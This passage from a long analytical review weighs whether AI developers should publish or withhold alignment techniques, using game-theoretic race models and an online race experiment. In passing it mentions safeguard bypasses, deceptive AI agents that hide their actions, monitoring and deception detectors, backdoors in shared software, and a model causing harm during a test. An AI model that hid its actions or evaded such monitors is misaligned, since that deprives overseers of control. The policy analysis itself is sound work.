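B does have some reason to adopt a technique that takes few resources, since a disaster would harm B too. Publication also lets other people pressure B. A regulator can't require a method it doesn't know about, and B's safety staff can't argue for one. *I Would Have Solved Alignment* adds that withholding further divides alignment researchers from the people who build frontier systems. If that is right, a habit of secrecy now would make it harder to get rivals to use a later result.

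Developers are quickest to adopt methods that also improve their products, as they did with reinforcement learning from human feedback. The results that rivals would adopt most readily may therefore be the ones that help capabilities most. Someone who argues for publishing such a result can't assume both that every rival will adopt it and that it won't help capabilities.

### Premise 4: The developer that withholds cannot be sure of winning

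If A were certain to win, B's methods wouldn't matter. With a 95% chance of winning, A would add only 0.75 points of risk by withholding the technique. A developer with a very large lead might reasonably accept that small increase.

Few developers can count on such a lead today, and some may overestimate their chances. If A believes it has a 95% chance of winning but the true chance is 60%, it underestimates the expected harm from secrecy by a factor of eight.

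Winning may not end the danger either. Suppose both developers eventually deploy, and each AI has its own independent chance of causing a disaster. If A withholds the technique, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.95 × 0.80 = 24%. If both use it, the chance is 1 − 0.95 × 0.95, or just under 10%. Withholding therefore raises the risk by about 14 percentage points, even if A always deploys first. Being likely to win protects A only if the first powerful AI prevents later ones from causing harm.

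### Premise 5: Secrecy costs outside criticism and duplicates work

So far the example has assumed that A's technique works as well as A thinks. Bostrom argues that developers can deceive themselves about safety more easily than about capability, because they get more objective feedback about what a system can do. It's obvious when a model can't solve a problem, but a safety flaw may go unnoticed for a long time. Outsiders can correct this optimism, and they may also care more about safety than employees who profit from the product.

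AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* predicts that if a company builds AGI secretly, only a few dozen people will have the job of checking whether it is aligned. Openness could bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to that question. This range is a guess, but a secret project would certainly be open to few people.

One objection is that outsiders who can study a system to make it safer can also find ways to make it more capable. Bostrom concedes that the two effects seem at first to cancel out, and that openness helps only if safety gains more from outside participation than capability does. If a group is already exceptionally altruistic and focused on safety, less conscientious newcomers could even weaken that focus.

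A developer can avoid part of this problem by publishing a safety method without releasing the system it is used on. Critics could then check the reasoning and try the method on other models. They would still struggle to find a flaw that appears only in the most capable system, which is why AI Futures Project wants researchers to have access to the latest models as well as written results.

Secrecy also wastes effort. Two companies may spend months testing the same idea, or repeat an experiment that a third has already found useless. Some duplication is valuable because replication catches mistakes, but somebody has to compare the results, and nobody can if both experiments are secret. Researchers can also become cautious in private conversation. MIRI, an alignment institute, doesn't publish most of its results by default, and *I Would Have Solved Alignment* quotes an account from the institute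 that concludes it "should have shared more".

### Premise 6: Secrecy breeds suspicion that speeds rivals up

*Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* quotes a message to Elon Musk from two of OpenAI's founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. They shared his concern that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship". The message is good evidence that people who build AI fear what a rival might do with it, but much weaker evidence that secrecy causes such fears or that DeepMind could have calmed them by publishing more alignment research.

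According to Bostrom, developers that expect to share in the benefits of AI even if they lose the race have less reason to put speed before safety. In Armstrong and colleagues' game, this amounts to lower enmity, which lets the leading developer take more safety precautions. Bostrom thinks openness about goals and governance could build trust that the benefits will be shared, together with steps like joint research and owning shares in each other's companies.

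AI Futures Project supports openness for almost the opposite reason. The essay's author once thought openness would intensify the race, but now expects rivals to race about as hard as they can whatever they hear. If so, publishing results does less harm than people feared, but secrecy can't make rivals go much faster either.

This premise is therefore the weakest of the six, though it may hold while rivals are still deciding whether to race. If a company hides all its research, a government can't tell whether it is working on safety or on a more powerful model, so the government may assume the latter and refuse to agree to pacing. Publishing alignment results would remove only part of that doubt. Publishing capabilities could backfire, since Karnofsky warns that impressive demonstrations may spur less careful developers to race harder.

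### When an alignment result speeds up capabilities

The strongest reason for secrecy is that some alignment research also makes AI more capable. Much of this debate concerns interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. *I Would Have Solved Alignment* quotes Nate Soares of MIRI, who supports interpretability research but encourages researchers to keep private any findings that could significantly advance capabilities.

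Some evidence suggests this can happen. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a Stanford blog post, credits close study of attention mechanisms with "numerous fundamental improvements". These mechanisms let a language model draw on relevant earlier parts of a text. The post treats the improvements as evidence that interpretability is useful, but they are also the kind of side effect Soares worries about.

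In the example with A and B, sharing the technique cut the risk from 11% to 5%. Suppose sharing it also speeds up capabilities, which leaves everyone less time to solve other safety problems. Sharing becomes worse than withholding if the lost time adds more than 6 percentage points of risk. A single technique would have to do a lot of damage to more than double the remaining risk. But the 6-point margin shrinks quickly if B is unlikely to win or may not use the technique.

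| B's chance of winning | Added risk that reverses the answer if B is sure to use the technique | Added risk that reverses it if B has a 50% chance of using it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 points | 0.75 points |
| 40% | 6 points | 3 points |
| 70% | 10.5 points | 5.25 points |

Each figure is the product of B's chance of winning, the chance that B uses the technique because A shared it, and the 15-point cut in risk. If the technique were less effective, a smaller added risk would be enough to make secrecy the better choice. For example, if it lowered the risk only from 20% to 17%, and B won 40% of the time and was sure to use it, an added risk of 1.2 points would be enough.

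A rival might also take only the part of a method that improves its product. Suppose that publication raises B's chance of winning from 40% to 60%, and that B has a 25% chance of using the method for safety. The risk is then 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 16.25% = 11.75%, slightly higher than if A had not published.

Supporters of secrecy add that capability researchers outnumber alignment researchers and have more money, so a result useful to both groups will mostly help capabilities. Alignment may also require a longer series of steps that must be done one after another, in which case losing time harms it more. Bostrom argues that safety work is probably fairly open already, so making AI research in general more open may mainly speed up everything else.

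A new idea by itself rarely improves capabilities, because researchers have more ideas than they can test and tend to ignore those without strong evidence. That should reassure someone deciding whether to publish a speculative blog post. A frontier developer that has already tested a method on its best model has more reason to worry, because the evidence that would persuade rivals to use the method for safety would also show them its commercial value.

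*I Would Have Solved Alignment* argues that researchers who avoid every result with implications for capabilities will avoid the alignment work most likely to succeed, because learning to align a general intelligence necessarily involves learning how to build one. But Critch (2024), in *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, warns against assuming that technical alignment work is certain to help humanity however people apply it, and says that no technical field offers that guarantee.

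### When a lower safety tax encourages more risk

A technique can make each AI safer and still increase the total risk if it leads developers to deploy systems they would otherwise have held back. *Sociotechnical AI safety*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, calls this the "ditch of danger". Developers have little reason to deploy a badly aligned system because it isn't useful, but a partly aligned one is useful enough to make money, even though nobody can fully trust it. Most of the harm from a disaster would fall on people other than the developers.

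In the stag hunt described earlier, two sides facing a 20% risk of disaster could both hold back, but at 5% each would build regardless of what the other did. A technique that lowers the risk from 20% to 5% could therefore lead two sides that would have safely held back to build anyway, with a 5% chance of disaster.

This doesn't give A a good reason to keep the technique from B, because A already has it and would build anyway. It would be a better reason for an independent researcher to keep the technique from every developer. Even then, fear of disaster would have to stop developers very reliably. If fear of a 20% risk stopped everyone three quarters of the time, the overall risk would be 0.25 × 20% = 5%, the same as after publication. If it stopped them less often, publishing would be safer. This year's delays at OpenAI and Anthropic lasted weeks, so expecting fear alone to stop every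 developer for good would be optimistic.

A partial solution may be more dangerous than a cheap one. If a technique removes the failures that testers can see but leaves hidden ones, developers might think they face a 5% risk when they still face 20%. A researcher can publish the technique's flaws along with it, but this won't help much if developers don't believe the remaining problem exists. Some developers, however, would probably deploy without any solution.

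### When a careful developer needs its lead

Bostrom points out that some safety work may be possible only once a system is almost finished. If the work takes six months, a developer with a large lead can stop and do it, while one in a tight race may have to choose between safety and first place. Openness about algorithms and source code would make the race tighter.

Bostrom exempts safety techniques from this conclusion. He writes that openness about them "seems unambiguously good" as long as it doesn't spill over too much into other kinds of openness. The argument from a careful leader therefore applies to an alignment result mainly when rivals could also use the result to gain capabilities or customers.

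In the example, B's use of the technique brings the risk down to 5% whoever wins, so a better chance of winning doesn't justify secrecy unless A also uses its lead to become safer. Suppose the secret technique attracts so many customers that A's chance of winning rises from 60% to 80%, and A uses the extra time to lower its own risk to 1%. The risk from withholding is then 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 20% = 4.8%, slightly below the 5% from sharing. If A's chance of winning rises but A doesn't become safer, the risk is 8%. If A becomes safer but its chance of winning stays at 60%, the risk is 8.6%.

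A would therefore have to gain a great deal from secrecy and use that gain for safety. Outsiders can't easily check whether it will. AI Futures Project's essay describes a change of mind on this point too. Its author used to think the best protection against bad people seizing power with AGI was for good people to build it first, but now believes the situation will be chaotic enough to tempt even good people to abuse their power.

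### When a finding helps attackers

Some safety findings are instructions for causing harm. A way around one model's safeguards may work on several companies' products, and publishing it immediately would help attackers before anyone could fix the problem.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) discusses related dangers in cooperation between countries such as the United States and China. Joint work could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, or help a rival more than it helps the country that shares. It could also expose secrets. For example, researchers estimating how much damage an AI could do to a country's digital infrastructure may need detailed knowledge of that infrastructure. A partner could insert a backdoor into shared software.

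Publishing a test can make it less useful, since developers may train models to pass it, intentionally or not. OpenAI built a new hacking test for Astra for this reason. An evaluator may want to publish a test's method and results but keep some of the questions private.

These dangers usually justify a delay or a smaller audience rather than permanent secrecy. A researcher can warn the affected developers first and publish after they have fixed the flaw, as computer-security researchers often do. This is harder with open-weight models, because their developers can't update copies people have already downloaded. A working attack on such a model could remain dangerous for as long as anyone uses the model.

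### Why a developer's motives don't settle the question

A developer may keep an alignment technique secret because a more reliable model sells better, hide a test result because it makes its model look bad, or withhold a finding because it fears misuse. These motives affect how much we should trust the developer, but they don't determine whether secrecy raises the risk. A company that hides a flaw in its safeguards to avoid embarrassment may also keep attackers from learning about it, and a researcher who withholds an interpretability method to prevent misuse may leave other developers with worse tools for detecting deception.

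Self-interest can also favour openness. Bostrom notes that AI researchers like to publish because it builds their reputations, so companies that allow it can hire better people. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* likewise argues that restrictions on publishing drive talent elsewhere. But a company can attract researchers and still protect its own reputation by publishing impressive results and withholding embarrassing ones. Outsiders would then get an overly favourable picture of how well its safety methods work.

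Whether a developer will share a result in confidence can help show why it keeps the result from the public. A developer worried about attackers could still tell a careful rival about a flaw, while one protecting a selling point would lose its advantage by doing so. A refusal doesn't prove a commercial motive, since the developer may also fear leaks or competition law. Karnofsky notes that companies cooperating to avoid a race would have to design their arrangements carefully to comply with antitrust rules.

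### Between full publication and secrecy

*Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* argues that governments should publish alignment methods but not capabilities. It lists interpretability tools, monitoring systems and the results of adversarial tests among the alignment work that helps capabilities least. For methods that advance both alignment and capabilities, it suggests removing the details that would help capabilities, although this would make the results harder for other researchers to reproduce. Where those details can't be removed, it argues that a small gain in capabilities is better than having everyone work in secret.

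This seems reasonable for a tool that detects deception, but the essay's broader claim that publishing alignment methods "costs nothing strategically" is hard to reconcile with its admission that reinforcement learning from human feedback improves both alignment and capability. If a method makes agents reliable enough to do more work, a rival country can benefit from it too.

Karnofsky would have developers share safety techniques widely and be more selective with demonstrations of what powerful systems can do. They would not share model weights, the learned numbers that amount to a working copy of the AI. He also recommends that companies practise making these decisions now, because a rule to publish everything or nothing would be too crude and early attempts will often go wrong.

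Developers could also share dual-use results only with people they trust. Justin Shovelain and Elliot Mckernon of Convergence Analysis, also quoted in *I Would Have Solved Alignment*, suggest this for some interpretability research. But this is likely to exclude the least careful developers, whose systems may need the results most.

Suppose A wins 50% of the time, a careful developer C wins 30%, and a careless developer B wins 20%, with the same risks as before. If A keeps the technique to itself, the total risk is 12.5%. Sharing it privately with C lowers the risk to 8%, and publishing it lowers the risk to 5%. The private circle achieves 60% of the possible reduction. It is the best option if the circle can prevent leaks and publication would add more than 3 points of risk by speeding up capabilities.

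Bucknall and colleagues think rival countries can cooperate more easily on verification and shared protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations. Verification means checking claims, such as how much computing power a developer used to train a model. Protocols include common standards for reporting accidents. Much of this work puts existing knowledge into an agreed form, so it reveals few secrets and does little to advance capabilities. A rival also learns fewer new safety techniques from it. Its main benefit may be to make an agreement on pacing possible.

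AI Futures Project recommends opening the systems themselves to scrutiny without releasing their weights. Companies would publish their best internal scores on capability tests, along with a safety case, a document explaining why they believe their systems are safe. They would also give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to the models they use internally. These measures would make outside criticism easier, but they would reveal much more about a company's progress than publishing an alignment technique would.

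As another compromise, Bostrom suggests that a developer could be open while dangerous AI is still far away and become more secretive as it gets closer, when a lead matters most. But rivals might not trust such a developer, because a promise of openness that it can withdraw at any time is a weak commitment to share the benefits of AI.

### When each side is right

The case for sharing an alignment technique is strong when the technique prevents serious failures, adds little to capabilities, and takes rivals few extra resources to use. A monitoring method that catches an agent hiding its actions would probably qualify. The case is stronger if several developers will deploy powerful systems, because any of them could then cause a disaster, even without winning the race. A developer that can't estimate its chance of winning should also lean towards sharing such a technique, because it can't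 rely on its own lead to make a less safe rival irrelevant.

Withholding a technique is right when publishing it would add more risk than rivals' use of it would remove. This is most likely for a method that greatly improves capabilities but only slightly improves safety, or one that rivals would adopt for its commercial value while ignoring its safety use. Withholding can also be right for a very careful developer with a large lead, but only if secrecy protects that lead and the developer uses the lead to make its AI much safer. An attack that nobody can yet defend against is a clearer case for secrecy, at least until the affected developers have had time to respond.

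Powerful dual-use methods are difficult cases because both the safety benefit and the added risk of sharing them may be large. Whether to share one depends on how many rivals would use it for safety and how much it would speed them up. Often only the method's developer can estimate these effects, and it has a commercial interest in the answer. An outside body could review such results confidentially and decide who should receive them, if it had the technical skill and no stake in any of the companies.

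## Formal models of hidden capabilities and shared discoveries

The argument for sharing an alignment technique is about safety knowledge, or what a developer knows about making its AI behave. But in most game-theoretic models of secrecy in AI races, the secret is how capable a player is compared with its rivals. In a few, players can share discoveries that make AI more capable. Hardly any include a safety technique that one developer has found and its rivals lack.

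### When knowing a rival's position raises the risk

In the game by Armstrong and colleagues, the team with the highest score for capability minus safety builds the first AI. When every team knows every other team's capability, the leader can be only as safe as its lead allows. The paper also solves the game for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own.

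Take two teams with enmity e, whose capabilities fall at random between 0 and μ. If they know nothing, both choose a safety level of μ/(2e). If each knows only its own capability c, it chooses c/(1 + e). If both know everything, the leader chooses D/e, where D is its lead. Safety can't go above 1 in any of these cases. The chance of disaster is then:

| Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (μ) | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know both capabilities |
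|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0% | 8% | 16% |

Complete ignorance is safest in every row, because a team that can't tell whether it is ahead or behind can't tell whether cutting safety would help it. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when people knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Developers can now compare released models on the same tests, so the last two columns matter more.

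Suppose enmity is 1 and the teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.8. If each team knows only its own capability, the stronger team chooses safety of 0.45, which leaves a 55% chance of disaster. If both capabilities are public, the stronger team learns that its lead is only 0.1 and cuts safety to 0.1, so the chance of disaster rises to 90%. But if the weaker team's capability is 0.1 and both capabilities are public, the stronger team can raise its safety to 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls to 20%.

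Publicity therefore helps when the gap is wide and hurts when it is narrow. Which effect is larger depends on μ. Teams that know only their own capability take large risks when they are weak, so the winner is reckless only if every team is weak. With two teams, the chance of that falls as 1/μ². When capabilities are public, the winner is reckless if the runner-up is close behind, and the chance of that falls more slowly, as 1/μ. This is why publicity does worse at μ = 3 in the table but better at μ = 1 when enmity is low.

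The result is a reason to be careful about revealing who is ahead. It supports withholding an alignment technique only if publishing the technique would also show how capable its developer's models are. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy about capabilities can make it harder for teams to build trust and reach agreements, an effect their game leaves out.

### How luck changes the result

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) extends this game to races that the better-placed side can lose. The players are two states developing a dangerous military technology. A state's chance of winning is 1/(1 + exp(−m × lead)), where the lead is its score minus the other state's and m measures how decisive the lead is. At m = 0, the winner is random. A lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning at m = 6 and 88% at m = 20. As m approaches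 infinity, the game becomes Armstrong and colleagues' version, in which the highest score always wins.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because each cut in safety raises the chance of winning by more. Decisiveness also determines whether it is safer for states to know each other's positions. In the paper's main simulation, public capabilities are more dangerous than private ones only when decisiveness, m, is above about 6. At that level, a state tied with its rival could raise its chance of winning from 50% to 95% by giving up half of all possible precautions. When luck plays a larger part, two states that find out they are close have little to gain from cutting corners, while a state that finds out it is far ahead can still be careful.

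Hiding a competitor's position in a race can calm its rivals, but it can also make the race worse by making that competitor look stronger than it is. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of the 1950s missile race. Nikita Khrushchev exaggerated Soviet missile production, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded with a rapid build-up, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. The example shows that this effect can occur, but it was chosen to fit the model, and the number of missiles a country builds is not a measure of how carefully it builds them.

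It is hard to say whether the AI race is decisive enough for publicity to be harmful. The paper suggests that early research is less decisive than the final stages of a race. It warned in 2023 that excitement about language models might make governments cut corners unnecessarily, since experts thought human-level AI was decades away. Progress has been much faster than those experts expected, but a lead of a few months has not yet let any company shut out its rivals. In the model, players act on what they believe, so a developer that expects the next breakthrough to decide the race will behave as if m were high.

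### When hidden progress makes pacing harder

Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy about capabilities makes it harder for firms to keep each other to a safe pace. In an extension of their model, new capabilities stay inside a firm for a fixed time, called the lag. They earn profits, add to the danger and become visible to the rival only after the lag. Suppose two firms advance no faster than safety research, and each threatens to race forever if it sees the other speed up. A firm that cheats can race for the whole lag before its rival notices. By then it has a lead that the rival can't close, because both firms have the same top speed.

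Under the paper's formulas, with its example values and a constant hazard of 0.9, sticking to the safe pace is worth 0.40 per unit of a firm's initial profits. Cheating by racing is worth 0.34 if the rival notices immediately and 0.42 if it never notices. Cheating breaks even when the rival's delay in noticing is a little over half the average time before racing would end in disaster. If the hazard is 0.6, the break-even delay is only about 5% of that time, so a fairly short period of secrecy could defeat an agreement that both firms would prefer.

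The lag matters only when the hazard is between the model's two cutoffs. Below the lower cutoff, firms race no matter how transparent they are. Above the upper cutoff, they can sustain pacing regardless of the lag, because racing is too dangerous even for a firm that nobody catches.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that developers could shorten the lag by letting an outside evaluator such as METR track their internal progress. One weakness of the extension is its assumption that a model does no harm until its developer deploys it. The Hugging Face incident showed that a model can do harm during a test.

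Players can use information differently in the two games, which explains why this result appears to contradict Armstrong and colleagues'. In Armstrong and colleagues' game, teams choose their safety levels once and can't respond to each other, so they can use information only to decide how much safety to give up. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond at any time, so they can use information to punish a rival that cheats, and the prospect of punishment deters both from cheating. The hidden information is also different, since Armstrong and colleagues' teams learn how skilled a rival happens to be, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms learn whether a rival has recently sped up.

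How the prize is divided also affects how much risk is worth taking. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the winner takes everything, so a tiny advantage can be worth a large risk. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model earn profits continuously, and one that is slightly behind keeps most of its business. Today's market is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's model, but the last step before a decisive breakthrough might be closer to Armstrong and colleagues'.

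An evaluator could perhaps get most of the benefit of transparency with little downside by reporting only whether each developer had kept to an agreed pace. Rivals would learn whether anyone had cheated, but not exactly how close the race was.

Transparency can backfire even when firms can react to each other. *Racing to Ruin* models two firms that can't start again once they stop, and neither knows for certain that the other is rational. If each firm learns too slowly that the other has stopped, racing forever becomes an equilibrium and disaster is certain. But Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, quotes the paper's finding that, when firms have an intermediate level of trust in each other, more transparency can at first remove the equilibrium in which both stop early. Each firm would rather wait until it sees its rival stop, and it loses little by waiting if it can detect the stop quickly.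 Even faster detection restores the equilibrium. With low trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. A partial improvement in monitoring could therefore be worse than none, if stopping is irreversible. Developers can restart a paused training run, as OpenAI did in August, so this danger is probably smaller for short pauses.

### Paying a laggard with discoveries

In the models described so far, players learn only about each other. In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft, Stafford and Trager (2022) study a leader that shares some of its discoveries with a rival in return for the rival leaving the race. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries that have given up nuclear weapons use civilian nuclear technology.

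In this model, two states do research that sometimes produces a discovery and sometimes causes an accident that harms both. Each discovery is useful by itself, and one of them will turn out to be "transformative AI", a breakthrough that ends the race, but nobody knows in advance which one. Under an agreement between them, the laggard stops its research, and the leader hands over an older discovery whenever it makes a new one, which keeps the gap between them constant. The leader keeps transformative AI for itself. If either side breaks the agreement, both go back to racing or the laggard drops out.

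Both sides can gain from this agreement. The leader is certain to finish first, the laggard gets a growing stock of technology without paying for research, and there are fewer accidents because only one side is experimenting. But both will accept it only under certain conditions. The further behind the laggard is, the more it wants the agreement and the less the leader has to fear from a race. In one of the paper's examples, the agreement works only when the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind, because the laggard would rather race if it is one behind and the leader would rather stop sharing if the gap is three or more.

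Higher stakes can make the agreement easier to reach. In that example, a state that loses the race is worse off by 4 per period. If that loss were only 1, the laggard would accept the agreement however far behind it was, but the leader would have so little to fear from a race that it wouldn't share at all. When ordinary discoveries are worth very little, a laggard that is far behind may give up without being offered anything.

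Stafford and Trager also compare sharing technology with paying the laggard. Payments leave the laggard further behind each year, until it is no longer a threat and the leader can stop paying. A laggard that expects this will refuse the agreement at the start. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to start racing again, which gives the leader a reason to keep its promise. In some cases, however, only payments work.

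An agreement can survive some secrecy. In one extension of the model, the laggard can do research secretly, at the risk of an accident that would reveal the work. In another, the laggard can't see whether the leader has made a discovery, so the leader has to share one on a fixed schedule. In both extensions, the agreement holds for some parameter values and fails for others. With a fixed schedule, it can also collapse if a run of bad luck leaves the leader with nothing to share.

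In this model, the leader mainly shares capability, but some safety knowledge comes with it. The laggard can use a shared discovery without risking an accident because the leader has already tested it. However, the draft doesn't model spending on AI safety separately. Its lesson for states also applies poorly to companies. A company that paid a competitor to stop its research would look a lot like a cartel, and with several laggards the leader would have to satisfy all of them at once.

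### Publishing every capability finding

Gan considers a much more extreme form of sharing, in which every developer immediately publishes all its capability findings. In the model, this slows developers to the pace that a common rule would set, although one might expect it to speed up AI.

In the model, publication removes both reasons for developers to rush. The first is that extra research improves a developer's chance of winning the prize. When everyone works from the same findings, no developer can arrive before the others, so this advantage disappears. The second is that a developer working separately can arrive a month earlier while adding only its own share of the industry's hazard. When developers share everything, one can arrive a month earlier only if all three do, and it then faces the added hazard from all three. Gan's lottery removes only the first reason, so capability research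 still gets 0.33% of computing power, compared with 0.06% under full publication.

Developers slow down, in other words, because research stops paying. That is also why none of them would want to follow the policy alone. Gan describes the result as a benchmark for complete and immediate publication, and names three ways in which real releases fall short:

- If a developer publishes late, it gets a head start. In the model, a one-month head start improves its odds against a rival by about 8%, and a three-month head start improves them by about 25%.
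- If a developer keeps some of its research private, it has a reason to speed up that research.
- Foreign rivals can read the published findings too, and the model leaves them out.

The last of these may be the most serious. If American companies published everything and a foreign developer published nothing, the foreign developer would have their research as well as its own and could pull ahead. The result also depends on every developer being able to use a finding equally well, but companies have different amounts of computing power.

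Gan disagrees with Armstrong and colleagues about what happens when developers are level. Armstrong and colleagues consider a tie the most dangerous situation, because a small cut in safety is enough to win, while Gan considers it the safest, because full publication makes it impossible to get ahead. Partial openness could produce the worst combination, in which rivals are close together and each can still win with a little private work. Bostrom's worry that openness about algorithms would tighten the race fits partial openness better than it fits Gan's case of full publication.

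*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), another preliminary draft, finds that the effect of closing a gap depends on enmity. Its players can deploy a technology now or wait until they understand it better. If enmity is only moderate, or the laggard is too weak to have much chance of winning, the laggard holds back, and catching up raises the risk. If enmity is high and the laggard is fairly strong, it may take large risks because it can't win otherwise. Catching up then lowers the risk, because the laggard can compete without taking such large risks. So sharing capabilities might reduce the risk if the rival would otherwise gamble, but could increase it if the rival would otherwise wait.

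### When both sides' precautions count

In Armstrong and colleagues' game, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax this assumption with what they call safety sharing, where the precautions of both sides determine how safe the outcome is. The two sides exchange no knowledge in this version. If the winner's share of responsibility is γ, overall safety is γ times the winner's safety level plus (1 − γ) times the loser's. At γ = 1 only the winner's safety level matters, and at γ = 0.5 both matter equally.

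Spreading the responsibility has two effects. A weaker state becomes more careful, because its choices now matter even if it loses. But each state also benefits less from its own precautions, even though they still slow it down. Economists call this moral hazard, and it resembles the problem with carbon emissions, where every country would like the others to make the cuts. The paper finds that when enmity is high, moral hazard outweighs the extra care.

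In one example, neither state knows its capability, enmity is 0.9, and each state chooses safety of 0.8 when only the winner matters. If both matter equally, safety falls to 0.44 and the chance of disaster rises from 20% to 56%. These numbers follow from the paper's formula for cases in which safety is below its maximum.

This version seems closer to the current industry than one in which only the winner can cause a disaster, since several companies already have powerful models in use. Its results suggest that fear of a shared hazard is not enough to make developers careful. In a forum summary of their work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager conclude that if losers can also cause disasters, policymakers should pay more attention to the most capable actors. They suggest sharing safety knowledge with the leader as one way to reduce shirking. This advice is sensible, but it isn't a result of the model,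 which doesn't include any safety knowledge that could be shared. They also warn against relying too heavily on any single model, including their own.

### When one side has a safety technique

*Safety Not Guaranteed* comes closest to modelling an alignment technique, by analysing what happens when a technology becomes safer at a given level of performance. Players may respond by deploying a version they would otherwise have held back, as in the "ditch of danger". Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation.

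Suppose developers can deploy a cautious version of an AI with a 5% chance of disaster or a powerful version with a 20% chance, and they choose the cautious one. A new technique then cuts the powerful version's risk to 10%, and they switch to that version, which doubles the chance of disaster. If the technique had cut the powerful version's risk to 3%, it would have made everyone safer despite the switch. And if the developers had already been using the powerful version, any reduction in its risk would have helped.

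That last case explains why the draft finds safety improvements more likely to reduce overall risk when enmity is high. Bitter rivals are more likely to be using the dangerous version already, so they have less room to respond to an improvement by taking more risk. This strengthens the case for sharing a technique during an intense race and weakens it when developers are still holding back. However, the draft treats the improvement as a change in the technology that both players face, not as knowledge that one of them has and could withhold.

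Gan's model has a similar gap, because safety knowledge builds up at the same rate for everyone and no developer ever has a safety result that another lacks. Gan does test what happens when safety research becomes more productive across the industry, which is roughly what wider sharing of safety methods might achieve. If it becomes 25% more productive, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% if developers kept the same pace. But they respond by raising capability research from 50% to 61% of their computing power, which cancels about a quarter of that reduction and leaves the risk at 66%.

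Armstrong and colleagues don't study a private technique either, but their game extends to one easily. Suppose a technique halves the speed that a team loses for each unit of safety. The leader is 0.3 ahead, enmity is 1 and both capabilities are public. Without the technique, the leader can afford safety of only 0.3. The result with the technique depends on who has it:

| Who has the technique | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
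|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.3 | 70% |
| Only the leader | 0.6 | 40% |
| Only the laggard | 0.3 | 70% |
| Both | 0.6 | 40% |

Withholding the technique does no harm if the leader finds it, because the leader is certain to win and the laggard's AI never matters. But if the laggard finds it and withholds it, the whole benefit is lost. At this level of enmity the laggard has no reason to share, since it considers the leader's success as bad as a disaster. At an enmity of 0.5 it does, because sharing would raise the leader's safety from 0.4 to 1 and the laggard's own expected payoff from 0.2 to 0.5.

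In this example, secrecy by the leader looks harmless only because the leader can't lose and the loser can't cause a disaster. In the earlier example with developers A and B, the leader could lose, and withholding added to the risk. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, luck affects who wins and the loser can cause a disaster, but nobody can discover a safety technique. Adding that possibility would show whether the help that sharing gives a careless rival outweighs the temptation for both sides to go faster once safety takes less effort.

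## Experiments in which people and language models play out an AI race

In a formal model, players make the choice that benefits them most. Real people may be more careful or more reckless than that, and a few researchers have begun to test this by having people play an AI race for money.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired strangers online and told each to act for a company competing for "technological supremacy". The game adapts a theoretical race that Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2022) also used in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*.

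### How the experiment worked

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward 1 step, and Unsafe moved them 1.5 steps. Each round also paid a small amount that depended on both choices:

| A player's earnings from one round | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player chooses Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Player chooses Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

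So Unsafe always paid more in the short run. After every round, the players saw each other's choice, earnings, progress and accumulated risk. The race had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and each later one, so nobody knew which round would be the last, but the expected length was nine rounds. The player with the most steps won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each.

At the end of the race, the winner could suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in it. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a winner who chose Unsafe in three out of nine rounds under the 60% maximum had a 20% chance of losing everything. Tied players each faced their own risk, calculated in the same way, and a player who lost the race faced none.

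If both players stick to one choice for the whole race, their expected earnings are:

| A player's expected earnings | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always choose Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always choose Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
| Player always Unsafe, rival always Safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Player always Safe, rival always Unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

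With a 10% maximum there is hardly a dilemma, since two Unsafe players earn slightly more than two Safe ones. With a 60% maximum, the payoffs form a stag hunt, in which each player earns more by matching the other's choice.

Players could also mix their choices, which makes the temptation stronger. Against a rival who always chooses Safe, a player who chooses Unsafe just once in a nine-round race wins by half a step. Even under the 90% maximum, that one choice carries only a 10% risk of a setback and raises expected earnings from 59 to about 99.

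### The predictions that failed

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before collecting data. They expected that people would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would predict how often they chose Unsafe.

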